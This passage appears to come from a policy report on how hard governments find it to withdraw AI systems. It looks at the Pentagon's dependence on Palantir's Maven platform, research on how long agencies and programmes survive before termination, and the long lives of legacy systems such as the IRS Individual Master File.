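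In practice, roughly three-quarters of the 2027 request would expand access to Maven. Stanley has described Maven as "Palantir's software-as-a-service product", meaning that the customer pays to use software that the company supplies and updates. The Pentagon now has to buy Maven through an Army agreement with Palantir alone, so officials would need a different contract to choose another platform.

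Opening Maven to other vendors does not solve this problem, and competition among them can strengthen the platform owner's position. If ten companies build applications on Maven, the Pentagon can replace any one of them fairly easily, but someone has to rebuild all ten applications if the platform changes. The same applies to AI models. Palantir said in 2024 that it would integrate other firms' AI into Maven, and in 2026 the Pentagon ordered its contractors to remove Anthropic's Claude but kept Palantir's platform.

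Feinberg has also directed money to Palantir by name. *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (Vincent, 2026) examines a one-page memo, titled "Funding Palantir", that he signed on 4 August 2026. In it, he told officials to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services through March 2027 and to look for further funding through 2028. The memo concerns delays in producing and maintaining munitions but specifies no product. A Pentagon official called it standard practice and said that the department issues similar memos for many companies, but declined to name any. It is therefore unclear whether Palantir received unusual treatment. If it did, the memo is a clear example of officials choosing a vendor before a product.

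There is some evidence on the other side. In early 2026 Pentagon leaders considered an Enterprise Command and Control Program Office, which would combine Maven with another CDAO system, Edge Data Mesh, in a new platform and program of record. DefenseScoop reported in August that Maven's new director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, was working on related plans, and that the department wanted command-and-control tools at the best value for taxpayers. A programme defined that broadly could keep its funding while Maven shrank or disappeared. Program-of-record status alone would not require the Pentagon to keep Palantir, but for now the third premise holds for Maven's platform, mainly because of the purchasing agreement and years of use.

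### Who owns Maven, and who could take it over?

Published accounts disagree about who owns Maven. Terrill describes it as a government-owned platform that Palantir developed. Tech Policy Press' *The good, bad, and really weird AI provisions*, a critical account of the annual defence bill, says that Palantir owns it and licenses it to the Army. The large orders for licences and Stanley's description fit the second account better. Both accounts could be partly right if the government owns the data and some of the models while Palantir owns the software that connects them.

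If the government has rights to the code, it could hire another company to maintain the same platform, and users might hardly notice. Replacing the vendor under a licence alone would require a rival's platform, new data connections and new security approvals. A licence also leaves the government more exposed to the vendor's decisions. Tech Policy Press describes fears that a contractor could shut off or restrict a missile-defence system supplied by subscription, and argues that Congress has ignored the same risk in surveillance and targeting software.

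The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the next defence policy bill would give the government wider rights to software by making "government-purpose rights" the default, according to Defense Daily. These rights generally allow the government to share software with other contractors for government work, but not for commercial use. A company that wanted an exemption would have to argue for it. However, the provision applies only to noncommercial products, and Maven might well be excluded because Palantir also sells its underlying platform to businesses. The bill would also bar the use of government data to train commercial models, according to War on the Rocks. That would protect the data but would not make it easier to move to another platform.

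Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, opposed a House amendment on the military's right to repair its equipment. He accepted that the problem was real but objected to giving the government broad rights to technology that companies had developed at their own expense, MeriTalk reported. His objection has some force here, because a company that expects the government to hand its code to competitors may charge more or decline to sell. The government could instead negotiate for the rights it needs before it depends on a product, but it has already lost much of its bargaining power over Maven.

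Recent purchasing reforms offer limited help with dependence on a single supplier. Congressional leaders promoted the fiscal 2026 defence act as the largest set of acquisition reforms in a generation, but negotiators dropped or weakened several provisions, according to Obis, in *Senate lawmakers bring back acquisition reforms dropped from final 2026 NDAA*. The Senate committee has revived some of them for 2027. One would make contractors tell the department when a price rises by more than 25 percent above the agreed bid or the previous year's price. That could alert the Pentagon to the expense of relying on one supplier, but it would not provide an alternative supplier.

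The Army requested $3.8 billion for its own Next-Generation Command and Control programme in fiscal 2027, Executive Gov reported, more than the request for Maven. Software from that programme might one day take over some of Maven's work, but it would first have to support the other services and the combatant commands, and connect to their data. Central Command's version of Maven alone drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since. A new supplier would also need secure computing for classified work, which Mazol described as one of the department's biggest challenges.

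A rough calculation suggests that retraining users would cost less than a tenth of the 2027 request for Maven. If each of 100,000 users needed two days of retraining, the total would be 200,000 working days, or about 909 years of work at 220 days a year. At $150,000 per person per year, that would cost about $136 million.

Running two platforms at once would be far more expensive. Suppose Maven costs $1.5 billion a year and a rival offers the same service for $1.2 billion. Saving $300 million at the end of each of the next five years is worth about $1.3 billion today at a 5 percent discount rate. If the Pentagon kept Maven running for a year while the rival came into service, it would pay an extra $1.2 billion up front, plus the $136 million for retraining. The switch would cost slightly more than it saved, even before the cost of new data connections and approvals. With a six-month overlap,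 the extra cost would fall to about $736 million, and the switch would save money if the connections and approvals cost less than about $560 million.

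## How often government programmes are ended

Maven has been in the five-year plan for less than a year, which is too short to show whether permanent status protects a programme from termination. Political scientists have studied much longer records, mostly of US civilian agencies and programmes. Some concluded that government organisations almost never end, and others that most end within a few decades. They disagree mainly because they studied different sets of organisations and counted different events as endings.

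### Measuring how long programmes last

The basic measure is the hazard rate, the chance that a programme still alive at the start of a year ends during that year. If 200 programmes are running on 1 January and ten of them end by 31 December, the hazard rate for that year is 5 percent. A survival curve shows the share of programmes still alive at each age. If the hazard rate h is the same every year, the share alive after t years is

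S(t) = (1 − h)ᵗ.

The difference between an annual hazard of 1 percent and one of 5 percent is hard to notice in a single year, but it grows over time. At 1 percent, 18 percent of programmes end within 20 years (0.99²⁰ = 0.82). At 5 percent, 64 percent do (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). Half of the programmes have ended after about 69 years at the lower rate and after less than 14 years at the higher one.

Most studies stop while many of their programmes are still running. Statisticians call these programmes right-censored, because they end after the period of observation. Suppose a study stops in 2020 and covers four programmes. Two have ended, one that ran from 2000 to 2005 and one that ran from 2000 to 2010. The other two, which began in 2000 and 2015, are still running. Treating the running programmes as permanent would imply that half of all programmes never end. Leaving them out would give an average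 duration of seven and a half years, which is too short because it includes only programmes that ended. Researchers can avoid both errors by counting every year in which a programme could have ended. The four ran for 5, 10, 20 and 5 years, so there were two endings in 40 programme-years, an average hazard of 5 percent a year.

### From "immortal" to "commonplace"

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) began the modern debate by comparing the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) reports that about 15 percent of the earlier group had disappeared, which averages about 0.3 percent a year. But the comparison misses any agency founded after 1923 and abolished before 1973. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, and he acknowledged that his selection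 strongly favoured continuity.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided the gap between the two dates by following agencies from their creation. He used the federal government's official manual to trace 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory bodies and educational and research institutions. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended. Lewis gives this as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent. His data cover 6,550 agency-years, so an agency's average chance of ending in a given year was about 3.8 percent, more than ten times the rate that Kaufman's figures imply.

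*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) later removed agencies that Congress or the president had meant to be temporary, along with a few misclassified cases. The result barely changed: 227 of the remaining 398 agencies had ended, at an average hazard of 3.6 percent. *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?* (Glor, 2013) gives a yearly rate of 1.12 percent for the same data. It divides the 57 percent that had ended by the 51 years of the study, as though every agency had existed since 1946, but many began much later and so had fewer years in which to end.

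Boin and his co-authors studied 63 federal organisations created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936, when his New Deal greatly expanded the government. Only 16 still existed in 2007. About 29 survived past their twelfth year, and 20 reached their fiftieth. An organisation's chance of ceasing to exist in a given year therefore averaged about 6 percent for the first 12 years and about 1 percent for the next 38.

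A program of record is closer to a spending programme than to an agency, which is an organisation with staff and a head. In *Duration models*, Corder describes his 2004 study of all federal programmes that lent money or guaranteed loans and were running in 1974 or created later. He treated a programme's last entry in the federal catalogue of domestic assistance as its end, because nobody could apply after that date. Glor reports that 56 percent of the programmes ended within the 26 years of the study.

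Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) followed 2,059 domestic programmes from 1971 to 2003. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, summarised their findings in a 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. In each of its first ten years, a programme had about a 1 percent chance of being terminated outright and a 4 to 5 percent chance of either dying or "mutating". About 15 percent died within 20 years. At a constant rate of 1 percent a year, 18 percent would have died, so the rate seems to have fallen to about 0.6 percent in the second decade.

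| Study | What it followed | What counted as an end | Share that ended | Average yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | Federal agencies alive in 1923 | Loss of the agency's continuous boundaries by 1973 | About 15% in 50 years | About 0.3% |
| Lewis | 426 agencies created 1946–97 | Abolition, or a change of name, location and function together | 59% by 1997 | 3.8% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 of these agencies, without temporary ones | Abolition, or a change of name, functions, staff and organisation together | 57% by 1997 | 3.6% |
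| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal organisations | Abolition, merger or split | 75% by 2007 | 2.5% |
| Corder | Federal credit programmes, from 1974 | Last entry in the federal catalogue | 56% in 26 years | At least 3% |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | 2,059 domestic programmes, 1971–2003 | Outright termination | About 15% in 20 years | About 1% in the first decade |

The yearly figures for the agency studies after Kaufman's are the number of endings divided by the years of exposure. Corder's yearly figure is a minimum because programmes created after 1974 had less than 26 years in which to end.

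Lewis and Glor also cite Kaufman's result in misleading ways. Lewis compares Kaufman's 27 dead agencies with a total of 421, which appears to include agencies created after 1923. Glor gives the death rate as 27 percent, apparently mistaking the number of dead agencies for a percentage.

### What counts as an ending

How durable programmes look depends on whether mutations are counted along with outright endings. At the rates Patashnik gives, about 10 percent of new programmes would end outright within ten years, and about 37 percent would either end or mutate, taking the middle of his range.

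An extreme example comes from Canada. The British colony of the Canadas had 49 departments at one time or another between 1841 and 1867. When it joined two other colonies to form the Canadian federation, all the remaining departments formally ceased to exist. The new government re-created all but one, which went to the provinces, and kept the entire staff. Glor records a mortality of 100 percent for the colony's departments, although presumably little changed except the name for most of the people working in them in 1867.

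In the United States too, government organisations are replaced far more often than they are terminated. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood counted 2,245 changes to the federal bureaucracy between 1933 and 1982. According to Glor, 14 percent were terminations and 49 percent were successions, which include mergers, splits and one organisation replacing another. She counts both as deaths, 1,414 in total, but fewer than a quarter of these were terminations. Her synthesis includes a similar pattern among American trade associations, 10.6 percent of which disbanded over 83 years. The figure rises to 32.7 percent when it includes those that merged, changed form or dropped out of the records.

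Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed twelve articles and found that how researchers define termination tends to depend on what they are interested in. Those who study political control often count reorganisations, and sometimes new names, because each is a decision by politicians about the structure of government. Those who study institutional history usually count only disbandment, because to them an organisation that adapts has survived. Two studies with broad definitions found that 58 and 71 percent of organisations had ended within 23 years. Kuipers and her co-authors would rather stop describing organisations as living or dying and study each kind of transition separately.

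Their suggestion suits AI withdrawal, because a reorganisation can leave a dangerous model in use. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board, and any software the work required could have moved with it. Congress also closed the Bureau of Mines that year. Within three months the bureau had gone, more than 1,200 employees had lost their jobs and most of its functions had stopped. Lewis's study counts both as terminations, but only the closure of the Bureau of Mines resembles withdrawing a whole system.

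### Does a budget line protect a programme?

If permanent status protects programmes, agencies with their own line in the federal budget should end less often than those without one. Lewis found that 62 percent of agencies had such a line, which he recorded mainly as a measure of size. Allowing for other differences, he estimated that a line reduced an agency's hazard of being ended by about 13 percent. His margin of error runs from a reduction of about a third to an increase of about 12 percent, so a line may protect agencies usefully or not at all. Carpenter and Lewis obtained almost the same estimate. The size of an agency's budget at its creation also made no clear difference.

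The legal basis of an agency mattered much more. In Lewis's data, agencies that Congress created by statute had about half the hazard of being ended that other agencies had. Ending them usually requires another statute, and they are more likely to win supporters on the congressional committees that authorise and fund them. Carpenter and Lewis separated the agencies without a statute into several groups and found that, compared with agencies created by executive order, the hazard was about a third lower for those created by a department's own order and about two-thirds lower for those created by statute.

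These results count against the simplest version of the first premise, that a budget line by itself makes a programme hard to end. Maven's status comes from a deputy secretary's memorandum, which a successor could reverse with another memorandum, so it is more like an agency created by departmental order than one created by Congress. The studies would give more reason to expect Maven to last if Congress wrote it into law.

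The comparison is limited because a program of record gets a place in a five-year plan and an office that defends it, and Lewis's variable measures neither. Agencies with a budget line may also tend to have a statute, which would make it harder to separate the effects of the two. The budget data are thinnest for defence, because many defence and foreign affairs agencies have no budget line of their own.

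Politics affected survival more than money did. According to Lewis, an agency was about 67 percent more likely to be ended at any given time when the president came from a different party from the one in office at its creation. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress, since divided government gives an agency's defenders more chances to block its abolition. It more than tripled when unified control passed from one party to the other. However, Democrats abolished 83 percent of the New Deal organisations that ended, even though their own party had created them. More than half of all the New Deal organisations were gone before Republicans next controlled Congress or the presidency. A programme's own supporters may close it when its task is finished or they find a better way to do it.

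War raised an agency's hazard of being closed to about two and a half times its peacetime level, because presidents reorganised the government to mobilise for it. This does not show that defence tools are more likely to be withdrawn in wartime, since most wartime reorganisation moves functions between offices, and war can greatly increase demand for a tool even when several agencies that used it are closed. Maven's growth during the war against Iran is consistent with that.

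### The first decade

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether government agencies become harder to end as they age. In 1967 Anthony Downs argued that they do, because a bureau gains supporters who depend on it. Others expected older agencies to be more vulnerable, because the politicians who created them leave office and the agencies drift from what those politicians' successors want.

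Carpenter and Lewis proposed a third pattern. Politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare events such as scandals and visible failures. They can hardly ever rebuild an agency after closing it, so they have a reason to wait for more evidence. Few agencies should therefore end in their first year, when little has gone wrong. The risk of closure should rise as failures accumulate, then fall once politicians have closed the worst agencies and learned that the rest are tolerable.

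The data mostly fit this pattern. The risk of termination peaked when agencies were about five years old in the simplest analysis, and between five and twelve in models that allowed for other influences. The initial rise is less certain than the later decline. In one model, the odds of termination were about twice as high in the fifth year as in the first, but the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. Corder found that the risk to credit programmes rose until they were about ten years old and then fell almost to zero. Patashnik also described a study by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead in which the chance that Congress would repeal a law rose for about a decade after the president signed it.

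The average hazard can fall over time even if no programme becomes more entrenched. Suppose half of all new programmes are weak, with a constant hazard of 10 percent a year, and half are strong, with a constant hazard of 1 percent. In the first year the average hazard is 5.5 percent. After 20 years, 82 percent of the strong programmes remain but only 12 percent of the weak ones, so the average hazard among the survivors is about 2.2 percent. The average falls because weak programmes tend to end sooner, leaving a larger share of strong ones. Both this sorting and Downs's accumulation of supporters probably affect real programmes, but the studies cannot establish how much each contributes.

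If weak programmes end early and good ones survive, an old AI programme has probably lasted because it works. But if programmes survive because users and contractors depend on them, one that has become dangerous could be as safe from termination as one that works well. Carpenter and Lewis's theory also assumes that politicians see the failures. They suggested that terminations should follow soon after visible failures but did not test this. An AI system whose errors go unnoticed could survive the decade when termination is most likely without anyone having a reason to end it.

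Larger federal deficits were associated with fewer terminations. An improvement of about $100 billion in the federal balance, in 1995 dollars, was associated with a hazard of termination about 50 percent higher. Carpenter and Lewis suggest that this is because ending an agency costs money at first, since the government has to pay severance, relocate staff, compensate the agency's supporters and set up whatever takes over its duties. In 1996 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary told Congress that abolishing her department would save little in the long run and raise costs in the short run. She cited a Congressional Budget Office study of earlier abolition proposals, which put the savings at $3.5 million, from removing her own office and its staff. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but the same argument applies to replacing a software platform, when an organisation has to pay for both the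 old and new platforms during the changeover.

The deficit result is weaker than it first appears. A surplus might encourage Congress to create large new agencies that absorb older ones, so Carpenter and Lewis allowed for the number of new agencies created each year. The effect then shrank and was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level in any of their three models. Even so, nothing in their results suggests that tight budgets lead governments to end unwanted programmes.

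### A law that presumes termination

Congress has tried to make termination the default for weapons programmes whose costs rise too far. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, a major programme is in "critical" breach if its cost per unit rises at least 25 percent above its current baseline or at least 50 percent above its original one. Since 2009 the law has presumed that the Department of Defense will terminate such a programme unless the defence secretary certifies that it should continue.

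The secretary has to certify that the programme is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would provide an acceptable capability, that the new cost estimates are reasonable, that the programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it, and that its management can control further costs. Secretaries have usually given the certification, so the law works mainly as a compulsory review. Even when the department keeps a programme, it has to restructure it and withdraw its most recent milestone approval.

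Dependence on a programme can defeat a presumption of termination. The secretary must certify that there is no acceptable and cheaper alternative, and can do so truthfully if the military has let the alternatives disappear. For a system that has already replaced its predecessors, as Maven reportedly has, this part of the test would become easier to pass with every year of use.

The law is also a poor fit for software bought by subscription. An aircraft or missile has a unit cost, but the unit is less obvious for a platform whose total cost rises because more people use it. Maven's requested budget rose roughly eightfold, largely to widen access, so the price per user may not have risen. Only a rise in cost triggers the review, so an AI model that became dangerous without becoming more expensive would not be reviewed under this law.

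Cancelled weapons can be a misleading guide to how easily the Pentagon abandons systems it already uses. When it cancels a weapon during development, few troops have trained on it and no operations depend on it. The contractor and its supporters in Congress may object, but commanders can continue with what they already have. For example, Microsoft's augmented-reality headset had never become part of soldiers' daily work when the Army decided to cut it back. The better comparison for an established AI platform would be a weapon that the military withdraws after years of use, with no successor ready.

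### How closely agencies resemble AI systems

These studies might not record a change that matters greatly to users of an AI system. When Feinberg moved Maven's administration from one agency to another, its name and function stayed the same. Under Lewis's rules, an agency transferred whole in this way has not ended. The government could also replace every model inside Maven without anyone recording a termination. The studies therefore provide evidence about how long the government stays committed to a function, but very little about how long it keeps a particular product.

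The studies also miss many small trials. Lewis left out offices too small for the government manual, and Corder included only programmes established enough to appear in a federal catalogue. Neither study would have counted the imagined summary tool during its trial. Trials probably end much more often than established programmes, because they have short agreements and few defenders. If so, comparing programs of record with trials would exaggerate the protection that permanent status gives.

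Termination is also less final for an AI model than for an agency. Congress cannot easily reassemble an agency's staff after dismissing them, and in Carpenter and Lewis's theory this is why politicians wait to end one. An office that disconnects a model can often reconnect it a week later, if the vendor still offers it and the security approval is still valid. By the same reasoning, officials should be quicker to withdraw a model whose safety is in doubt. A platform such as Maven is more like an agency, because withdrawing it would disperse trained staff and break connections that took years to build.

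Vendors seem to disappear sooner than agencies. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp and colleagues (2015) examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. A company's risk of disappearing was roughly constant at any age, and half of the companies were gone after about a decade. This corresponds to a risk of about 6.7 percent a year, against 3.8 percent for Lewis's agencies. Mergers and acquisitions caused many more of these disappearances than liquidation, and a buyer often keeps supplying the same product. At these rates, a typical listed vendor that signed a ten-year agreement today would have about an even chance of still being a separate listed company when the agreement ended, while about two-thirds of agencies would still exist.

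## How long old government computer systems stay in use

The second premise of the lock-in argument is that protected systems last a long time. The best-known evidence for it comes from legacy systems, which are old systems still in use whose technology is outdated or hard to support. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) asked 24 large federal agencies to each name the three legacy systems they most needed to modernise, and the agencies named 69 in total. The report scored each system on 16 attributes, including age, programming language, running costs and security risk, and identified the 11 with the highest scores.

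These 11 systems were between 23 and 60 years old, with a median age of 41. The oldest belonged to the Defense Department, which had no plan to modernise it. Eight used outdated programming languages, four depended on unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security weaknesses. The Environmental Protection Agency could not fix the weaknesses in its system without modernising it, because manufacturers no longer supported the hardware. GAO kept the systems' names secret to avoid giving attackers a list of targets. GAO director Kevin Walsh said in the GAO podcast *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025) that the systems handle work such as tax processing, biometrics and the control of dams and power plants.

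GAO had made a similar list in 2019, of ten systems that by its count cost about $337 million a year in total to run. By February 2025 agencies had finished modernising three of them, at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Defense Department, according to FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems* (2025). Agencies expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more. The Department of Homeland Security had no completion date for the tenth.

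Agencies modernised three of the ten systems on the list in five years and eight months, a rate of about 6 percent a year. At that rate, they would modernise half of the list in about 11 years. Ten systems are too few for a firm estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be between 1 and 17 percent a year. Most of the systems had already been running for decades before those 11 years began.

### What the lists leave out

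GAO was looking for systems in poor condition, and a system's age counted towards its score. A system that an agency replaced after six years could not have appeared on the list, so the ages of the 11 systems are not evidence of how long a typical system lasts.

Even a complete survey of the systems in use would overstate the typical lifetime. Suppose an agency launches ten systems every year, nine that last five years and one that lasts 50. Their average lifetime is nine and a half years. After 50 years, the agency has 45 short-lived systems in use and 50 long-lived ones. An auditor would therefore find that more than half of the systems are long-lived, although only a tenth of those launched were. If the auditor asks for the three worst, all three will probably be decades old.

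The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimated that legacy systems made up 28 percent of systems in UK central government departments in 2024, up from 26 percent in 2023. The increase is uncertain because a later passage instead gives 26 percent as the growth in legacy systems since 2023. The share ranged from 10 to 60 percent among central government organisations and reached about 70 percent in some police forces. About 15 percent of the people surveyed could not estimate the share for their own organisation.

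If these estimates are roughly right, most systems in UK departments are not legacy systems. The British definition covers any system, whatever its age, that the supplier no longer supports, that nobody can update, or that has become too expensive or risky. A very old system may therefore not count as legacy if it has been well maintained. British systems can stay in use for decades. The Police National Computer dates from 1974 and was still the main database of criminal records for front-line police in 2023, according to *Digital transformation in government* (2023), a report by the NAO, the UK's public spending auditor.

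There appears to be no study of how long ordinary government systems last. The broadest count for a single agency comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, which had 334 legacy systems and had identified 107 as candidates for retirement, according to ExecutiveGov's *IG Report Highlights Lack of Plans for Replacing Legacy Systems at IRS*.

The evidence supports a narrower premise, that a system many others depend on can last for half a century. Maven is becoming that kind of system. The hypothetical summary tool would not be one during its trial, but it might become one after a hundred commands built their morning briefings around it.

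### Why replacement takes so long

Much of the 80 percent of federal technology spending that goes to existing systems would be needed even without lock-in, because every organisation has to spend heavily on keeping its systems going. In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found that upkeep took 70 to 85 percent of the technology budget at bodies such as the Department for Work and Pensions and NHS England. It took 67 to 70 percent in heavily regulated private industries, and about 60 percent at the companies most advanced in digital technology. If the American figure is comparable, reducing upkeep to the regulated companies' share would free about 10 to 13 percent of the budget, or $10 billion to $13 billion a year.

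Officials cannot easily move money from running an old system to replacing it, because the old system still has to work every day. The Treasury Department's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* shows about $493 million for mainframes and other computing services in fiscal 2027, all of it for operations rather than development. The IRS reported three tax filing seasons in a row without an outage caused by this infrastructure, which gives it good reason to be cautious about changes. By contrast, development accounts for $144 million of the $263 million planned for the agency's case management software.

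Half of the respondents to the British survey said that money set aside for replacing old systems was frequently spent on other things. The agency that licenses drivers and vehicles, for example, delayed its modernisation projects to pay for changes in electric vehicle policy. UK departments had no funding to repair 28 percent of the legacy systems they had rated as most dangerous.

An agency also has to run the old system alongside its replacement for a time, in case the replacement fails. In October 2022 the Pentagon ordered some of its organisations to use MyTravel, a new commercial travel-booking system. GAO reported that the Pentagon abandoned the effort the following May and sent users back to the Defense Travel System. Having this fallback prevented a worse failure, but it also left the old system in use. Walsh warned that an agency might instead never switch the old system off and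 have to maintain both. Only three of the 11 systems on GAO's 2025 list had a complete modernisation plan, including arrangements for retiring the old system.

The people who understand the old code are also leaving. Several of the listed systems use COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, or assembly language, which is written for a particular type of processor. Few programmers now learn either. According to Walsh, many of the staff who maintained these systems have retired, and some manufacturers have gone out of business, so agencies cannot buy spare parts. The IRS recently lost 23 percent of its technology staff, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*. Losing these staff makes an old system more expensive to maintain. It also makes the system harder to replace, because new programmers have to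 work out what the old code does before they can reproduce it.

Delay also weakens the financial case for replacement. The National Taxpayers Union reports that the IRS's file of business taxpayers costs $332 million a year to run. The agency initially estimated that modernising it would cost $549 million, but an independent assessment put the figure at $1.25 billion. The British review found that legacy systems often cost three to four times as much to maintain as modern ones. Suppose a modern business file cost a third as much to run as the present one, saving $221 million a year. If the IRS could pay the $1.25 billion and switch today, ten years of savings would be worth about $1.71 billion at a 5 percent discount rate, a net gain of about $460 million. If it spread the spending over ten years and the savings started only then, the next ten years of savings would be worth $1.05 billion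 today and the spending $965 million. The gain would shrink to about $84 million, and running both systems together for a year would use up most of that.

### Replacing the main taxpayer file

The IRS has kept the accounts of individual taxpayers in the Individual Master File since the 1960s, and nearly all its other systems depend on that file directly or indirectly. It abandoned its first replacement project in 2009 and began a second the same year. The second project's database was unreliable at first. In 2013 inspectors found that it needed 2.4 million corrections and that the IRS had been unable to check 431 columns of data for accuracy, according to Tax Notes. The deadline for replacing some of the old file's functions slipped from 2014 to 2023, according to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025). By September 2024 the IRS had spent $2 billion on the project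 and planned to finish in fiscal 2028.

The most complex part is the code that posts transactions to taxpayers' accounts and settles them. In 2016 the IRS started a project to rewrite two assembly-language programs in Java, a modern language. TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, describes tests in which the new programs' output had to match that of the old ones. Some mismatches came from errors in the new code, and others from inconsistencies in the old file that did no harm in daily use but that the team still had to find and deal with.

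The IRS originally required the engine to complete 38 defect-free processing cycles before it could run in parallel with the old system. The team could not meet this standard in time, so the chief information officer allowed the parallel run to begin in April 2024 while programmers were still fixing defects. The run would not cover the peak of the filing season, so the engine would first handle the heaviest load after it went live. The old file also had to stay ready as a fallback, and testing the engine required capacity on a mainframe already busy with both systems.

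The IRS then postponed the switch from January 2025 until after that year's filing season. The delay could cost up to $70 million, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). The agency planned to keep the old system running for a time after the switch, its commissioner said in Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024).

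In March 2025 the IRS paused its modernisation programmes to evaluate AI technology first, according to The Star's *US IRS pauses modernization investments to evaluate AI technology* (2025). The prospect of better technology thus helped keep a 1960s system in use. Brookings' *Modernization and technology* notes that the agency later drafted nine new initiatives to replace its 23 existing programmes but has not published the details.

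Government Executive (2025) reported that the new engine was still due to go live in July 2025. It is unclear whether that happened. In a privacy assessment approved in May 2026, the IRS (2026) described the Individual Master File as a core system that still updates taxpayers' accounts every night on an IBM mainframe. The assessment lists 37 connections to other IRS systems and outside agencies, and a complete replacement would have to preserve or rebuild each one that is still needed.

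The IRS owns and operates this file and is not locked in by a vendor, yet it has been trying to replace the file for well over a decade. So even if the Pentagon owned Maven's code, it might not be able to replace the system quickly.

AI may make such replacements faster. The IRS plans to use it to convert the Integrated Data Retrieval System, which more than 60,000 employees use every day to look up and change taxpayers' accounts, from COBOL to Java. The new screens will closely match the old ones, so staff will need little retraining, and the agency can reuse its existing tests. If this works, the long lives of past systems will be a poor guide to how long future ones last. But the tax engine's delays came largely from finding and fixing mismatches with the old system, and translating code faster saves less time if that work remains slow.

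### A bill that would require plans

In 2016 GAO recommended that the White House budget office direct agencies to identify the legacy systems they needed to modernise. The office has not done so, and GAO now wants Congress to consider requiring modernisation plans by law. FedScoop's *House bill wants CIOs, agency heads to hit the gas* (2026) reported that a bipartisan group of representatives introduced a bill with a similar aim, H.R. 8408, in April 2026. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Legacy IT Reduction Act of 2026*, would give agencies one year to inventory their legacy systems and two years to produce a plan for modernising them.

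The bill authorises no new money, although a lack of money is one of the main reasons agencies keep old systems. Agencies would have to write new plans every five years, but the act would expire six years after it became law, a year before the second plans were due. It also exempts national security systems. Under US law these include systems for the command and control of military forces, so the bill would almost certainly not apply to Maven. Its inventories would leave out systems that agencies had already retired, so they would not show how long government systems usually last.

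H.R. 8408 was still with the House oversight committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 8408 (119th)* (2026). It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. An earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *Legacy IT Reduction Act of 2023*, got through committee in May 2024 but never became law.

### Will AI systems last as long?

An agency can keep running old software without its maker if it has the program and machines that can run it. The Environmental Protection Agency still uses its 51-year-old system this way, although manufacturers have stopped supporting the hardware. A hosted AI model runs on computers that the vendor or a cloud company controls, and the customer sends it requests over a network. The vendor can switch the model off, and vendors retire older models on their own schedules. A government is therefore unlikely to still be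 using a hosted model from 2026 in 2066, and more likely to lose a model while its staff still depend on it.

An AI model is more like old code when an agency has its own copy. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and an agency can run such a model on its own machines for as long as it likes. This is attractive for a secret network with no outside connection. But if the developer stops issuing corrections, the agency has to fix any faults itself or live with them. Under the British definition, the model could become a legacy system within a couple of years.

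The platform around a model is much more like the taxpayer file. A replacement for Maven would have to work with its many data sources and with the reports that units now file through it, just as a new tax engine has to work with the systems around it. These connections can outlast many models. Staff may keep using a report format designed around the limits of a 2026 model long after that model is gone, because other offices have built software that reads the format.

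Unlike the IRS's taxpayer file, Maven belongs to a company, Palantir, which licenses it to the Pentagon and updates it. As long as the Pentagon pays and Palantir stays in business, Maven is less likely than the IRS's system to end up on parts that nobody supports. But the IRS could keep running its own code whenever a replacement failed. The Pentagon could become as dependent on Maven as the IRS is on its file, yet be unable to run Maven without Palantir's cooperation.

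An agency that subscribes to an AI service pays for it every year, so each successful deployment adds to the running costs that already leave little money for replacing old systems. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found that government departments can get capital funding more easily than the operating money that subscriptions require.

AI systems need a different kind of parallel run. Two versions of a tax program should calculate the same refund, so staff have to explain any difference. Because two language models will almost never write the same summary, an office has to compare how often each makes serious mistakes. If the imagined tool omits casualty figures once in 10,000 summaries, a new model would have to produce about 30,000 in a row without an omission to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it omits them less often. At a hundred summaries a day across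 all the commands, that would take 300 days.

The office could finish much sooner by testing the new model on archived reports, if someone had recorded which ones contained casualty figures. A command that keeps its original reports and a record of known errors can test a new model quickly. A command that keeps only the finished summaries would have nothing reliable to test it against, and might have to run both models side by side for most of a year.

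## Updating a model inside an approved system

Suppose the company behind the imagined summary tool learns why the tool omits casualty figures and can train a version that omits them less often. This should be the easiest kind of change, because the office would keep its vendor, platform and routines. On a classified network it can still take months, partly because the vendor can't monitor the model in use or install the new version.

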